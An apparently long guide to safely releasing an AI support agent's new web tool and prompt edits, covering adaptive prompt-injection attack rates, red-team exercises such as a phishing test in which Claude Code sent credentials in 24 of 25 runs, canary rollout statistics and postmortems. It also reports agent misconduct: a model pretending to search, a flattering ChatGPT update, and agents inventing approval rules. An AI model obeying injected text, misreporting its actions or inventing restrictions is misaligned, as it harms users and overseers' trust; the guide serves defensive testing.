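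The fixed strings also ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.49%, while Sonnet 5's was four times as high, at 2.05%. Once the attacks adapted, they succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, so a team that chose between the two on the fixed test would have picked the one more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded less often against both models when the attacker had to change something in the application rather than just influence the answer, with rates of 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

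Adapting an attack doesn't have to take many tries. *IterInject* (2026) attacked four open models on 248 cases each and used the feedback from every failure to write the next version of the attack. It succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases, and only 19 of those successes came from the unrevised starting attacks. On average, the first success came at the third version.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the hardest recent test, in which 16 agents attacked each of 100 scenarios. The attackers worked in eight pairs, shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and had 320 tries between them. They planted text meant to get the target agent to make a harmless call to an unrelated tool, such as logging a blood pressure reading while it was booking a tutor. An attack counted only if the target called the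 right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the attackers broke 13 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within 320. At a steady rate, they would have broken about 13 of the remaining 87 scenarios in the last 170 tries, but they broke 21. That fits attackers who learn as they go, though the numbers are small. Attackers broke far more scenarios against the other targets, reaching 90 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99 for each of three open models by the end.

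These rates do not apply directly to data theft. A model may refuse to send out private notes even though it would log a stranger's blood pressure, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The comparison between attackers is more useful to a team planning tests. Three weaker Gemini models, each with 150 tries per scenario, failed against Argon in all 100 scenarios. By the rule above, that result puts the share of vulnerable scenarios at no more than 3%. Argon, attacking itself, then succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios, so the 3% bound had depended as much on the weaker attackers as on the model they attacked.

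The shop should therefore use the strongest model it can get to write and revise the attacks, show that model how the agent responded, and reuse the attacks that succeed. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies. When the researchers added each successful attack to a shared list during the test, the proportion of scenarios in which no attack succeeded fell from 35% to 5%.

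A small company will still have weaker attack tools than the big developers. OpenAI trained its own attack model, which it presents in *GPT-Red* (2026), because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their attack software private for fear of misuse. The one reproducible open-source tool that Kurakin's team could find succeeded in two of 80 scenarios in their trial.

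### Refusal and enforced limits

A test pass that depends on the model refusing the attack can therefore become invalid when a stronger attacking model comes out, even if the shop changes nothing. Refusal can also fail almost completely when the attacker reaches the model through its user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The employee had pasted in the attacker's prompt, so the instruction came from the user the model is supposed to follow. Anthropic's defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here there were none. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. With only 25 runs, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 80% to nearly 100%, but even the lowest rate in that range is too high to justify relying on the model.

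The shop can copy this exercise with little effort. A tester plays an employee tricked by a caller and directly asks the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with Ada Fenn's notes attached. The team should assume that the agent will comply, and check that the control blocks the call.

Attacks that work need careful storage. When Anthropic's staff discussed the successful prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. They added a canary string to the thread to notice if an agent picked it up.

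Software that scans for attacks is an advisory check, like the model's own refusals, even when it runs outside the main model. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. This helps, but an attacker can still make repeated attempts. OpenAI advises never relying on such checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

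If the control is instead a fixed rule in ordinary code that refuses every address outside the three carriers' sites, the thousandth hostile ticket is no more likely than the first to connect the agent to the attacker's server, however well it is written. The remaining risk is that the rule allows too much or that data can leave some other way. Claude Cowork's original proxy would have passed a test that sent files to an unknown server but failed one that sent them to Anthropic's own API with a stranger's key, and somebody had to think of that second test. Testers have a better chance of listing every operation that three permitted sites offer than every sentence that might persuade a model.

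Experiments on enforced limits support the same conclusion, but the evidence is still thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy outside the agent's model. Attacks on a Slack agent succeeded 58% of the time without Progent. With it, the average success rate across three applications was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for one designed to get round the defence. By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks in 2025 got past twelve popular defences and raised success rates from almost zero to over 90%. According to the Progent study, its tests used a single weak attack on one weak model, so its low figure may reflect the attack as much as the defence. Progent also uses a language model to write and update its policies, and an attacker could try to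 manipulate that model, a risk that a fixed list of carriers avoids.

Before testing, the shop should decide how each result will affect the release. If a token reaches the attacker's server, the release stops. Blocked attempts need not stop it if the control also passed the direct tests and the team has investigated any increase in such attempts over the old version. If only the model's refusal protects the data from an attacker, the path is still open, and the person responsible for the data must either accept the risk or have the path blocked. An acceptance should record the measured rate, the number of tries, and the attacking and defending models. It should expire when the shop changes its model or a much stronger attacker becomes available.

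## Running the canary

The control on `fetch_url` held in the test environment, so the shop can start giving the new version to real users. Suppose its support department has 2,000 employees who each run about 100 agent sessions a week, or 200,000 in total. The tool can open only the three carriers' sites, and the person responsible for the data has accepted the nine remaining paths. The release then goes through five stages:

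| Stage | Who has the new version | What `fetch_url` does | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Nobody | The application records the address and returns a faked page | The review and security tests are complete | The team can explain every kind of address requested |
| Staff | 20 developers and volunteers | Opens a page after a person approves it | Somebody has tried the switch that turns the tool off | 200 calls over three days have raised no open objection |
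| First share | 5% of employees | Opens pages without asking | The server refuses the tool to everyone else | A full week of results meets the promotion rules |
| Wider shares | 25%, then 50% | The same | The previous share met the rules | The larger group meets them too |
| Everyone | All employees | The same | The 50% share met the rules | Ordinary monitoring takes over |

The shop chose all of these figures itself except the 5%. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation with a similar order, which starts with replay and sandboxing, followed by a canary, independent review and then wider release. Because the review comes after the canary, someone who did not build the change can judge the results before most users get the change.

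### The dry run

During a dry run, the old version answers the employee as usual while the application sends a copy of the session to the new version. The tools that read the shop's records work normally. When the model calls `fetch_url`, the application records the address and whether the control would have allowed it, but does not open the page.

Repeating real sessions with live tools would be dangerous. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system can charge real customers, and a copied session with a refund tool could refund the same order twice. Even opening a link can cancel a booking. The copied session also needs its own memory, or the live agent will later read what the copy saved.

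The recorded calls show how often the agent tries to open a page, which sites it requests, and how many harmless links the control would refuse. If many customers use a fourth carrier, the team learns this before it affects any employee.

After the first recorded call, the results become less reliable. The model is waiting for a web page, and whatever the application returns will influence its next step:

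| Faked result | What the agent may do next | How this distorts the dry run |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | Try again, or open another link | The log contains too many calls |
| The same "delivered" page every time | Tell the customer that a lost parcel has arrived | The draft replies are wrong for reasons unrelated to the tool |
| A page that another model invents | Carry on as if the page were real | Later steps depend on the other model's guesses |

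The team can trust the first faked call in each session because all the results before it are real, but should treat later calls as a rough guide.

OpenAI has measured how realistic simulated tool results can be. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5 before releasing that model, with another model simulating the tool results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain that using live tools could have caused the leaks they wanted to predict. The researchers then showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated sessions. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, a matching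 copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network access.

The shop can't expect the same realism for `fetch_url`, because a new tool has no database of past calls. OpenAI cautions that past traffic may not match what people do after a new tool arrives, and employees who know that the agent opens links will probably paste in more of them.

Forecasts from a simulation can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and suspect a mismatch in their sampling software that they have since fixed. A dry run is therefore better at finding a fault than at predicting how often it will occur.

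For tools that change data, GitHub's *Safe Rollout* adds a stage in which the agent makes its changes in a disposable copy of the system. A preview of a refund can show that the agent chose the wrong amount, but not that two sessions refund the same order at the same moment. GitHub also advises teams to store what the agent proposed at the time rather than reconstruct it from logs later.

Dry-run logs need protection because they hold private data from real sessions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that evaluation can itself leak data and calls for redaction and access control. The survey also recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool code and policy with every session. The team will need this information to compare the two groups.

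### From staff to wider shares

The shop's users are all employees, so the staff stage consists of developers and a few support volunteers who know they are testing. They make the first live calls and approve each one. With 200 calls split among 20 people, each person approves about ten, few enough to read the addresses.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) bases the choice of mode on what the agent can do. Splitting live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that changes records or triggers outside processes may need a dry run or human approval instead. The shop's agent only read and summarised until it gained `fetch_url`, which can trigger an action on another site.

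AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic when a release first reaches ordinary users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the same range for prompt changes and suggests monitoring them for 24 to 48 hours. AWS gives no calculation to support the range, so a team should treat it as a convention and check that it yields enough sessions.

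The shop should run the canary for a whole week rather than two days, because people may use a service very differently at weekends, as Google points out. The shop counts a ticket as resolved only if the customer doesn't reopen it within three days, so the last results arrive three days after the week ends. Google also describes the mistake of measuring over a longer period than the canary ran. A team that judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour may blame the new version for errors that happened before the canary started.

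Google suggests using the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, while the group is small, and adding subtler measures as it grows. Some faults appear only under heavy load. A carrier may not notice page requests from 100 employees but might block the shop's server when 2,000 use the tool.

Expanding a canary in stages helps only if the team waits for results before each increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday, completed it on Friday, and watched early usage over the weekend. The problem became clear on Sunday, two days after the update had reached everyone.

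### Assigning users to the two groups

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes randomly assigning users to the two versions. The shop's users are its employees, but the shop could also assign requests, sessions or customers.

Assigning each request separately would be easiest to set up, but a session contains several requests. The agent could open a web page under the new version and continue under the old one, with the page's text still in its context. Assigning whole sessions avoids this, but if each session has a 5% chance of getting the new version, an employee who runs 100 sessions in a week has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of getting it at least once. The shop would therefore expose nearly all of its employees instead of the intended 5%.

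Assigning employees keeps the exposure at 5%. It also keeps each employee's memory on one side of the comparison, though shared records can still connect the two groups:

1. An employee in the canary group asks for a summary, and the agent opens a carrier's page.
2. The employee saves the summary as a staff note about the customer.
3. The next day, a colleague in the control group receives another ticket from that customer.
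4. The colleague's agent reads the note, although it can't open web pages itself.

If the note is accurate, it also improves the control group's answers, so the comparison understates the tool's benefit. If the note contains an attacker's instruction from the page, the attack reaches an employee who never had the tool. Google gives a similar example from conventional software, where the canary's response changes a client's next request, which then goes to the control.

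Assigning customers would keep each customer's notes within one version, but employees would then switch between versions all day. If each support team serves its own customers, the shop can avoid both problems by assigning whole teams. This leaves fewer independent groups, which makes chance differences between the canary and control larger. If customers move between teams, the application can store the agent's version with each note. The shop can then repeat the analysis without the control sessions that read notes from the canary.

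### Keeping the tool out of the control group

The shop's server should determine an employee's group from the account they signed in with. A setting in the browser isn't enough, because the employee or a faulty page could change it. For control sessions, the server leaves `fetch_url` out of the tool descriptions.

The server also has to refuse calls to the new tool from control sessions. A model can request a tool it wasn't offered, for example because a ticket or saved note names it. If the application runs any function the model names, the control group has the tool in practice. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends a registry and gateway so that an agent can't use an unknown tool just because it can discover or invoke it. The network rule for the three carriers' sites should likewise apply only to canary sessions.

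The team can check that the canary and control groups are separate by having a script request `fetch_url` from a control session and confirming that the server refuses. During the canary, it should investigate any other such request from the control group. Either the two groups are sharing something the team overlooked, or somebody is trying to use the tool through a ticket.

### One canary at a time

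Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results, and they make it harder for engineers to work out the state of the system when something goes wrong.

With agents, overlapping canaries can also create a combination that nobody reviewed. Suppose the shop tests `fetch_url` on a random 5% of employees and a payment records tool on another random 5%. On average, 5 of the 2,000 employees (0.05 × 0.05 × 2,000) will get both. Their agents will have 12 data-theft paths instead of 9, and neither tool's review will have covered the extra three.

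A change during the canary causes a similar problem. If the team rewrites the description of `fetch_url` on Wednesday, the week's results mix two versions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats each edited version as a new candidate, unless the team has separately justified a method for learning during the canary. The shop would therefore have to repeat the security tests on the edited version and restart the count.

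Some teams skip the control group and compare this week with last week. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a service's metrics. If a carrier's drivers went on strike during the canary, customers would send more angry tickets and success would fall, whatever the agent did. A simultaneous control group would be affected by the same strike. Davidovič and Beyer add, anecdotally, that canaries at Google have behaved very differently in before/after comparisons and simultaneous ones.

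Google also recommends checking absolute targets, such as a minimum success rate, in case both versions get worse together.

### A low-risk group or a representative one

The shop could start with employees who handle questions about opening hours and gift cards, because their tickets contain little private data. A theft would then do less harm, as long as the credentials in those employees' sessions give access only to those tickets and the notes on those customers.

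Results from a canary limited to gift card tickets might not apply to other tickets. Gift card tickets contain few parcel links, so the agent would rarely use the new tool. The agent would also never process the long staff notes and angry correspondence that make other tickets difficult. Google says a canary should be large, long and varied enough to represent the whole deployment, but acknowledges that its requirements can conflict.

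The shop could instead keep a representative group and switch off `read_staff_notes` during the canary. This would put less data at risk and cut the number of paths from nine to six. But the shop would be testing a different version from the one it plans to release, and switching the tool back on would restore the other three paths and require another canary.

Using both groups in turn is better. A day or two with the low-risk group can reveal crashes and obvious mistakes at little risk. The team then runs the canary on a randomly chosen 5% and uses only the data from that 5% to decide on promotion. The extra step is more useful for a company whose agent handles medical or financial records than for one whose most sensitive data is a delivery address.

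### How many sessions the comparison needs

Suppose the old version completes 90% of tasks, and the shop wants to notice if the new one completes only 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real drop of that size. For two equal groups, the number of sessions in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770.

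The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the drop. Halving the drop to 1.5 points therefore raises the number of sessions needed almost fourfold, to about 6,700 in each group.

The 5% canary produces 10,000 sessions in a week, which looks like plenty. But the formula assumes that sessions are independent, and sessions from one employee are often alike because some people write clearer requests or get harder tickets. If each employee contributes *m* sessions and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between employees, then

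effective sessions = actual sessions / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

With 100 sessions per employee and *ρ* = 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 10,000 sessions are equivalent to about 1,680 independent ones. That is slightly too few to compare with a control group of the same size. If all 1,900 other employees serve as the control, the control's average is much more precise, so the canary needs only about 1,030 effective sessions. The shop can estimate *ρ* from old sessions before it starts.

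The team can learn more from the same week by separately analyzing the tickets that the new tool is most likely to affect. Suppose one ticket in ten contains a carrier's link, and the tool lowers success on those tickets from 90% to 80%. Success across all tickets then falls only to 89%, and detecting that drop takes about 14,700 independent sessions in each group. Among tickets with a link, about 200 in each group are enough. The team has to select these tickets by whether they contain a link, not by whether the session used `fetch_url`, because no session in the control group did. It still needs to check the other tickets, since a new tool can also make the model worse at using the old ones.

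At a company with 2,000 sessions a week, a 5% canary would get 100 sessions a week and take over four months to collect 1,770. The company would do better to send a larger share of sessions to the canary and rely more on the control that limits the tool.

Checking the results every day also makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, each using the usual 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes tests developed at Netflix that allow continuous monitoring and early stopping without exceeding the planned rate of false alarms. The shop can use such a test to stop a bad version on Tuesday, but it should still complete the full week before promoting a good one.

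Finding no significant drop doesn't prove that the new version is good enough. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90.0% of 1,770 independent sessions and the new version in 88.9% of another 1,770. The usual test finds no significant difference, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 0.9, so it still includes the three-point drop that the shop wanted to rule out. The promotion rule should therefore require the whole interval to lie above −3 points.

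### What a quiet canary misses

An attack on the agent may be far rarer than a failed task. If 1 session in 100,000 carries an attack, the chance that the canary's 10,000 sessions contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

In about nine weeks out of ten, the canary will therefore encounter no attacks, so its results won't show whether `fetch_url` is vulnerable to them. A 95% chance of encountering even one attack would take about 300,000 sessions, or 30 weeks at the canary's current size. A larger control group would not help, because that group doesn't have the tool.

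Even a canary that receives an attack may not expose the weakness, since most attacks may fail. In the shop's tests, one hostile ticket in 20 got the agent to request the outbound call. At that rate, a week's canary has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one such request.

Replaying more traffic has the same limit. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For example, it says a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance is about 10%, as in the shop's canary, because the ratio is the same. OpenAI recommends deliberately attacking the system to find such failures.

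The calculation assumes that attacks arrive at random, but attackers choose when to attack. Few outsiders know about a tool that 100 employees are trying, and interest may rise sharply after it is announced. For example, researchers published an attack on Notion's agent a day after its release. Attacks may therefore be less frequent during a canary than afterwards. A persistent attacker can still reach the tool when the canary share is small. If tickets go to employees at random, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance of reaching the canary group at least once.

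The canary reduces exposure to attacks. With 200,000 sessions a week, a full release would receive two attacks a week on average, while the 5% canary receives 0.1. This gives the shop a better chance of finding any undiscovered flaw in the tool through further tests before anyone exploits it.

### Rules for promotion

A company that combines usage and security results into one score can promote an unsafe tool. Suppose it gives 40% of the score to task success, 40% to time saved and 20% to security, and promotes any version that scores at least 75 out of 100. A version that gets full marks for task success and time saved but zero for security, because it lets attackers steal data, scores 80 and is released to everyone.

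OpenAI's flattering update shows how good usage figures can outweigh a warning even without a formula. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call". The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the usage comparison looks good. The problem was the model's manner rather than data theft, but here too the usage figures didn't measure what was wrong.

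Separate conditions prevent this kind of trade. Under the rule for ordinary experiments in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), every guardrail metric (one the change must not harm) has to stay within an agreed margin. No metric may be significantly worse, and no test of the experiment's own quality may fail. Similarly, Google's canary service fails the whole evaluation if any one check fails. Because every added check can also fail by chance, the team should choose a few in advance. Google suggests no more than a dozen.

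The shop can write its rule as a list and promote the version only if it meets every condition:

1. **Tested version:** The model, prompt, tool definitions and code match the version that passed the security tests.
2. **Data-theft paths:** Each path has a working block or an acceptance that has not expired.
3. **Live security signals:** No canary token has appeared outside the system, and the team has explained every refused request that contained private data.
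4. **Task success:** The 95% interval for the change lies above −3 points.
5. **Other usage measures:** None of the few that the team chose in advance is significantly worse, and all meet their absolute targets.
6. **Sound experiment:** The canary received close to 5% of employees and their sessions. A much lower share of sessions might mean that crashed ones are missing from the log.

The live security signals can stop a release but can't replace the security tests. The person responsible for the data should decide on the first three conditions, and the product team should decide on the rest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and someone with authority to stop it. The shop should name that person before the first employee gets the tool.

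Suppose that task success in the canary rises from 90% to 94% and employees ask for everyone to get the tool. On Thursday, a tester repeats the attacks with a stronger model and uses a redirect on one carrier's site to get a canary token to the attacker's server. The release fails the second condition, regardless of the four-point gain. The shop turns off `fetch_url` for the canary group, fixes the control, and starts again from the security tests.

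## Releasing a change to a prompt

Suppose the shop has fixed the redirect and released `fetch_url` to all employees. A developer then finds that the agent asks employees too many questions, and changes one sentence of the system prompt from "If a ticket is unclear, ask the employee" to "If a ticket is unclear, use your tools to find the missing detail before you ask." The tools and their permissions stay the same, so a script that compares the two manifests finds no difference. But the agent will probably ask fewer questions, call its tools more often and open more web pages.

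Anthropic made a similar edit to its Claude chat product in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found a new section with an instruction to try an available tool before asking the user to clear up an ambiguity. He also had Claude list its tools and believed the list had not changed. AWS considers it a common mistake to treat such edits as low-risk because they involve no code.

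### What a prompt can and cannot change

A prompt affects how likely an action is. The tools, permissions and network rules determine whether the action is possible.

It is hard to guess the size of an edit's effect from its wording. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied agents that write a summary for whichever session continues their work. Some summaries claimed that an action needed approval when nobody had said so. The researchers replaced a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval", with one that limited approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. They ran two small models on the same tasks under both prompts. Out of 3,305 matched pairs of summaries, 59 (1.8%) had an invented restriction only under the old prompt and nine (0.3%) only under the new one.

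*From Evidence to Action* (2026), by contrast, found that an explicit warning made almost no difference. The researchers withheld the evidence that would have justified an action and counted how often three agents acted anyway. Without a warning, the agents acted in 23, 20 and 23 of 43 cases. When the prompt warned them that support was missing, they acted in 21, 20 and 21. With so few cases, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the warning is not a reliable safeguard when agents still act about half the time.

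Some teams use an instruction in the prompt to keep two tools apart. Suppose the shop's prompt also says "Never open a link after reading staff notes", and a developer wants to delete that line because it interferes with parcel tracking. Deleting it doesn't open a path for data theft, because that path was already open with the line in place, so the count of nine paths stays the same.

The warning may still have lowered the risk. In the shop's tests, 15 of 300 hostile tickets got the agent to request the outbound call. If the warning cuts that to five, the rate falls from 5% to about 1.7%. An attacker who sends 100 tickets then has an 81% chance of getting at least one request, compared with 99.4% without the warning. If the shop needs to keep the two tools apart, ordinary code should withdraw `fetch_url` as soon as the agent has read staff notes, so that no prompt edit can bring the tools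 back together.

A prompt edit changes the exploitable capability set only if it adds private data to the prompt. For example, if a developer pastes unpublished discount codes into the system prompt, the prompt becomes a private source present in every session, and the agent has 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 paths. A password in the prompt could do more damage if one of the tools can use it.

### Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code

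The best-documented case of a harmful prompt edit concerns quality rather than security. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models themselves:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
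| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default because long pauses made the application look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic later called the decision the wrong tradeoff.

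The second change affected the notes Claude makes while it reasons, which normally stay in the session so that it can see why it took earlier steps. Anthropic meant to clear old notes once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared them again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and made odd tool choices.

Only the third change was an edit to the prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more. In several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic found no regression on the evaluations (sets of test tasks) it ran. It released the instruction on 16 April, together with Opus 4.7.

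During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The evidence for the 3% drop is limited. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran in the second round, how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop, or whether it means percentage points. A team that runs enough evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance, though chance is less likely here because both models showed the drop. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't list.

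The drop would have been hard to see in ordinary use. Anyone who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got the new model and the new instruction on the same day, so improvements from the model could have hidden the drop caused by the instruction. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 also got the instruction, although Anthropic had written it to address a habit of the newer model.

### Why the faults looked like random variation

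Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates, only the first two were live at the same time, from 26 March to 7 April. In that period, a user might have medium effort, a session with missing notes, both or neither, and could move between these states by changing a setting or leaving a session idle. From 10 to 16 April, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three faults. A plot of complaints over time would have shown quality declining, recovering and declining again, with different symptoms in each decline.

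The second fault affected only sessions that users resumed after an hour, so an average over all sessions would have diluted its effect. The same would be true of a fault limited to tickets with carriers' links.

Anthropic called these resumed sessions a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in fresh ones. His habits may be unusual, but Anthropic could have checked its usage logs to see how common these sessions were before deciding what to test.

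Anthropic's staff didn't reproduce the problems at first. Many of them used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue ablating the prompt line by line. It has also promised that instructions written for one model will apply only to that model, and that more staff will use the exact public build. For any change that could make Claude less intelligent, it will add gradual rollouts and soak periods, during which a change stays at a limited stage long enough for problems to appear. These measures address the faults, but a gradual rollout would have caught the problem with the length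 limit only if Anthropic had compared users with and without the limit on something it harmed.

Ablation can also show that text is unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The length limit had also passed weeks of evaluations, so how far this result can be trusted depends on what the tests cover. Coding tests would not show, for example, whether a deleted line had made the agent more careful with passwords.

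### Tool descriptions as prompts

A team that ablates only its system prompt may leave most of the text it sends to the model untested. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code release they examined, the system prompt made up 13% of the characters and the tool definitions 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions.

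Edits to descriptions can have large effects. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave a model two tools that did exactly the same thing and changed the description of one. They showed every pair in both orders, because the order itself had a strong effect: with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original:

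| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in a professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Added claim that it is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The share of cases in which GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly fell only slightly, from 81.0% with identical descriptions to 78.9% when one description included the claim that its tool was the most effective. A canary that measured only task success could easily have missed a sevenfold difference in which tool ran.

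Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August and September 2026. Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the tool with `recipient_id` in 1% to 10% of cases. When that field was called `receiver` instead, they chose the tool in 35% to 51% of cases. The researchers think that `recipient_id` suggests an account number rather than an email address, and the drop disappeared when both fields had the same written description. A developer who renames a field to tidy the code can therefore cause models to almost stop choosing the tool.

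Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *ToolTweak* (2025) automatically rewrote a tool's name and description to raise its share of selections from around 20% to as much as 81%.

All three experiments made tools compete for the same job, so they exaggerate the effect for an agent whose tools have distinct purposes. In Li and colleagues' tests, when a request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool every time. But two of the shop agent's tools, `look_up_order` and `fetch_url`, can both show where a parcel is. If somebody adds "best source for delivery status" to the description of `fetch_url`, the agent may stop using an internal record and start contacting outside servers, while the employee still gets a correct answer.

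Adding tools can also make a model choose tools less accurately, though the evidence is mixed. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that three small models lost about ten percentage points of accuracy in finding the right tool when the list grew from ten to 100. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but used almost twice as many tokens with 200. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted into the model's context and the agent completed none of the tasks. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a drop as large as the one in *HumanMCP*.

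The way a team packages the same abilities into tools also matters. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools for coding agents over 11,700 runs, keeping the underlying information and actions similar. Natural-language search raised the agents' access to relevant files by more than 11%. That helps a coding agent, but opening more files also exposes it to more private data and more text written by strangers.

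Agents sometimes ignore a useful tool. In *CodeCompass* (2026), coding agents had a tool that maps the dependencies between parts of a program, but they didn't call it in 51 of 88 trials. They averaged 99.5% when they used it and 80.2% when they didn't. The tool may not explain the whole gap, because they used it more on some kinds of task than on others. A team can learn little about a tool from a canary if the agent rarely calls it.

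### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a change to the instructions avoids review. IT-Online quotes a statement from xAI that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's account on X on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had got round the review process. xAI promised checks to prevent this, round-the-clock monitoring, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

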